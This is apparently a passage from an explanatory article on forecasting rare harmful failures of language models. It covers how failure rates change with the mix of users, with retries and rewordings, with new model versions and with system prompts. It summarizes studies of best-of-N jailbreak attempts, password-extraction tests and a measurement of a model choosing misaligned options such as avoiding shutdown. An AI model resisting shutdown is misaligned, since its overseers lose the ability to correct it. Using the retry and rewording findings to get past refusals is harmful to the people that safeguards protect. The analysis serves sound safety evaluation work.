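The spread of p(x) determines how R responds when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a model's users were mostly schools, and a group of chemical companies then starts to use it. If the dangerous prompts of the mixed case grow from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 as a result, the average failure rate becomes

R = 0.1 × 10^-3 = 10^-4

This is 100 times the old rate, although the model and every p(x) are unchanged. In the even case, the new users don't change the rate, because their prompts fail as rarely as everyone else's.

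| Case | R at first | R after dangerous prompts become 100 times as common | Highest R that any mix of prompts can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10^-6 | 10^-6 (no prompt is more dangerous than another) | 10^-6 |
| Mixed | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 |
| Concentrated | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 1 |

R is an average of the p(x) values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Worst-query risk is therefore an upper limit on the failure rate after a change of users, provided that the new users send no prompts more dangerous than those already measured. An operator who knows only R can use a weaker limit. If no prompt's share of all uses grows by more than a factor of c, the new rate is at most c times the old one, because no term w(x) p(x) in the sum grows by more than that factor. This limit does not cover prompts that nobody sent before, because their share grows from zero and no finite c is large enough.

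On the propensity reading, the model is as likely to fail on any given prompt as it was before the change. But a hundredfold rise in logged failures looks like a fault in the model unless someone compares failure rates for the same kinds of prompt before and after.

Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of prompts and left changes in the kind of prompt to later work. Schwarzer and Niekum tested one such change on a small model told to keep a password secret, using prompts that tried to make it reveal the password. When the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment contained the others, the squared error of the forecast rose to about 4.5 times its earlier size. They also proved that two populations of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst prompts, if the deployment is large enough. So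 a test set that resembles real use on average may still be a poor guide to the worst failures in deployment.

### One user, 1,000 attempts

Retries change the mix in a different way. If a prompt fails with probability p on each try and a user sends it 1,000 times with fresh seeds, the probability of at least one failure is 1 - (1 - p)^1,000.

| Case | If the prompt is one that can fail | If the prompt is a random one |
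|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Mixed | 0.63 | 0.00063 |
| Concentrated | 1 | 0.000001 |

A user who picks a prompt at random and retries it 1,000 times is no more dangerous than 1,000 users who each send one random prompt. In the mixed and concentrated cases, such a user is less likely to see any failure. But people who keep trying have usually chosen their request for a reason. If they want something that the model should refuse, the column for prompts that can fail applies to them. A stated rate of one per million is then very misleading, because in the mixed case they need 1,000 attempts on average to get a failure, not a million.

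Limiting each user to 10 attempts per prompt would reduce the probability of a failure from 63% to 1% in the mixed case, but would not change it in the concentrated case, where the first attempt already fails.

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A has p = 0.5 on 10% of requests and never fails on the rest, while model B has p = 0.01 on every request. With one attempt per request, A fails on 5% of requests and B on 1%. After 1,000 attempts per request, A has failed at least once on 10% of requests and B on nearly all of them. Angell and colleagues found a similar reversal: Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but to more requests after 1,000 answers each.

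*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* predicts the effect of many attempts from a few by fitting a Beta distribution to the results for all requests. The fitted distribution allows for failure probabilities too small to show up in a short test. If each request's observed failure rate were used as its p(x) instead, a request with no failures in 100 attempts would be predicted never to fail.

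The test covered 159 harmful requests, two models and three ways of altering the prompts between attempts. The researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the percentage of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The obvious method was wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and the fitted distribution by 1.7. They warn that the fit may change with a different set of requests, so an operator can't assume that a fit to harmful requests also holds for ordinary ones.

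Users rarely repeat a prompt exactly. After a refusal, they often rephrase the request, and each wording has its own p(x). For the Phi-4 request with p(x) = 5 × 10^-12, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 exact repetitions is 5 × 10^-9, whereas a single attempt with the most harmful rewording has a failure probability of 1.5 × 10^-3. Tests that repeat one wording can therefore greatly underestimate the risk from a persistent user, even when their estimate of p(x) for that wording is accurate.

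### When p(x) itself changes

A new model version has new weights, so every p(x) may change, including those on prompts the developer did not mean to affect. The average, R, can stay the same even when this happens. Suppose a new version of the model in the mixed case always fails on one in every 1,000 dangerous prompts and never fails on the rest. R is then 10^-3 × 10^-3 × 1 = 10^-6, as before, but the deployment has gone from the mixed case to the concentrated one. The worst-query risk is now 1, so anyone who relied on the old version's 10^-3 would underestimate it by a factor of 1,000.

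Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately changed the spread of failure probabilities by training models so that the method of Jones and colleagues would predict the models' worst failures more accurately. In an early version of the password test, the squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They then blocked changes that would raise a prompt's risk. With that restriction, training made the forecasts far more accurate and also lowered the highest risk.

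The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model, has a similar effect. It is part of x, so strictly speaking, changing it means that the model receives different prompts. An operator who thinks of the prompt as only the user's message will see the failure probability of the same prompt change. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields. They then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions, such as one that would help it avoid being shut down. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts, they predicted the highest probability among tens of thousands to within about 15% on average. They also tried the harder task of predicting how many system prompts would push the probability above one half when none in the sample had done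 so, and were wrong by a factor of about 11. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not show what the model would do in open-ended use.

Changing the temperature changes the token probabilities but not the weights or the prompts. For the requests that gave a harmful answer only under sampling, p(x) was 0 under greedy decoding and above 0 at temperature 1. But a temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee that the answers vary. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) told several models how many of 10 coin flips had landed heads and asked them to predict the number in 100 flips. At temperature 1, GPT-4o mini behaved almost deterministically, as if it multiplied the number by ten, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions varied. All the models' answers varied when they were asked how long a man of a given age would live. The results cover only two tasks and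 older models, but they show that the same model at the same temperature can have a p(x) close to 0 or 1 on one prompt and an intermediate value on another.
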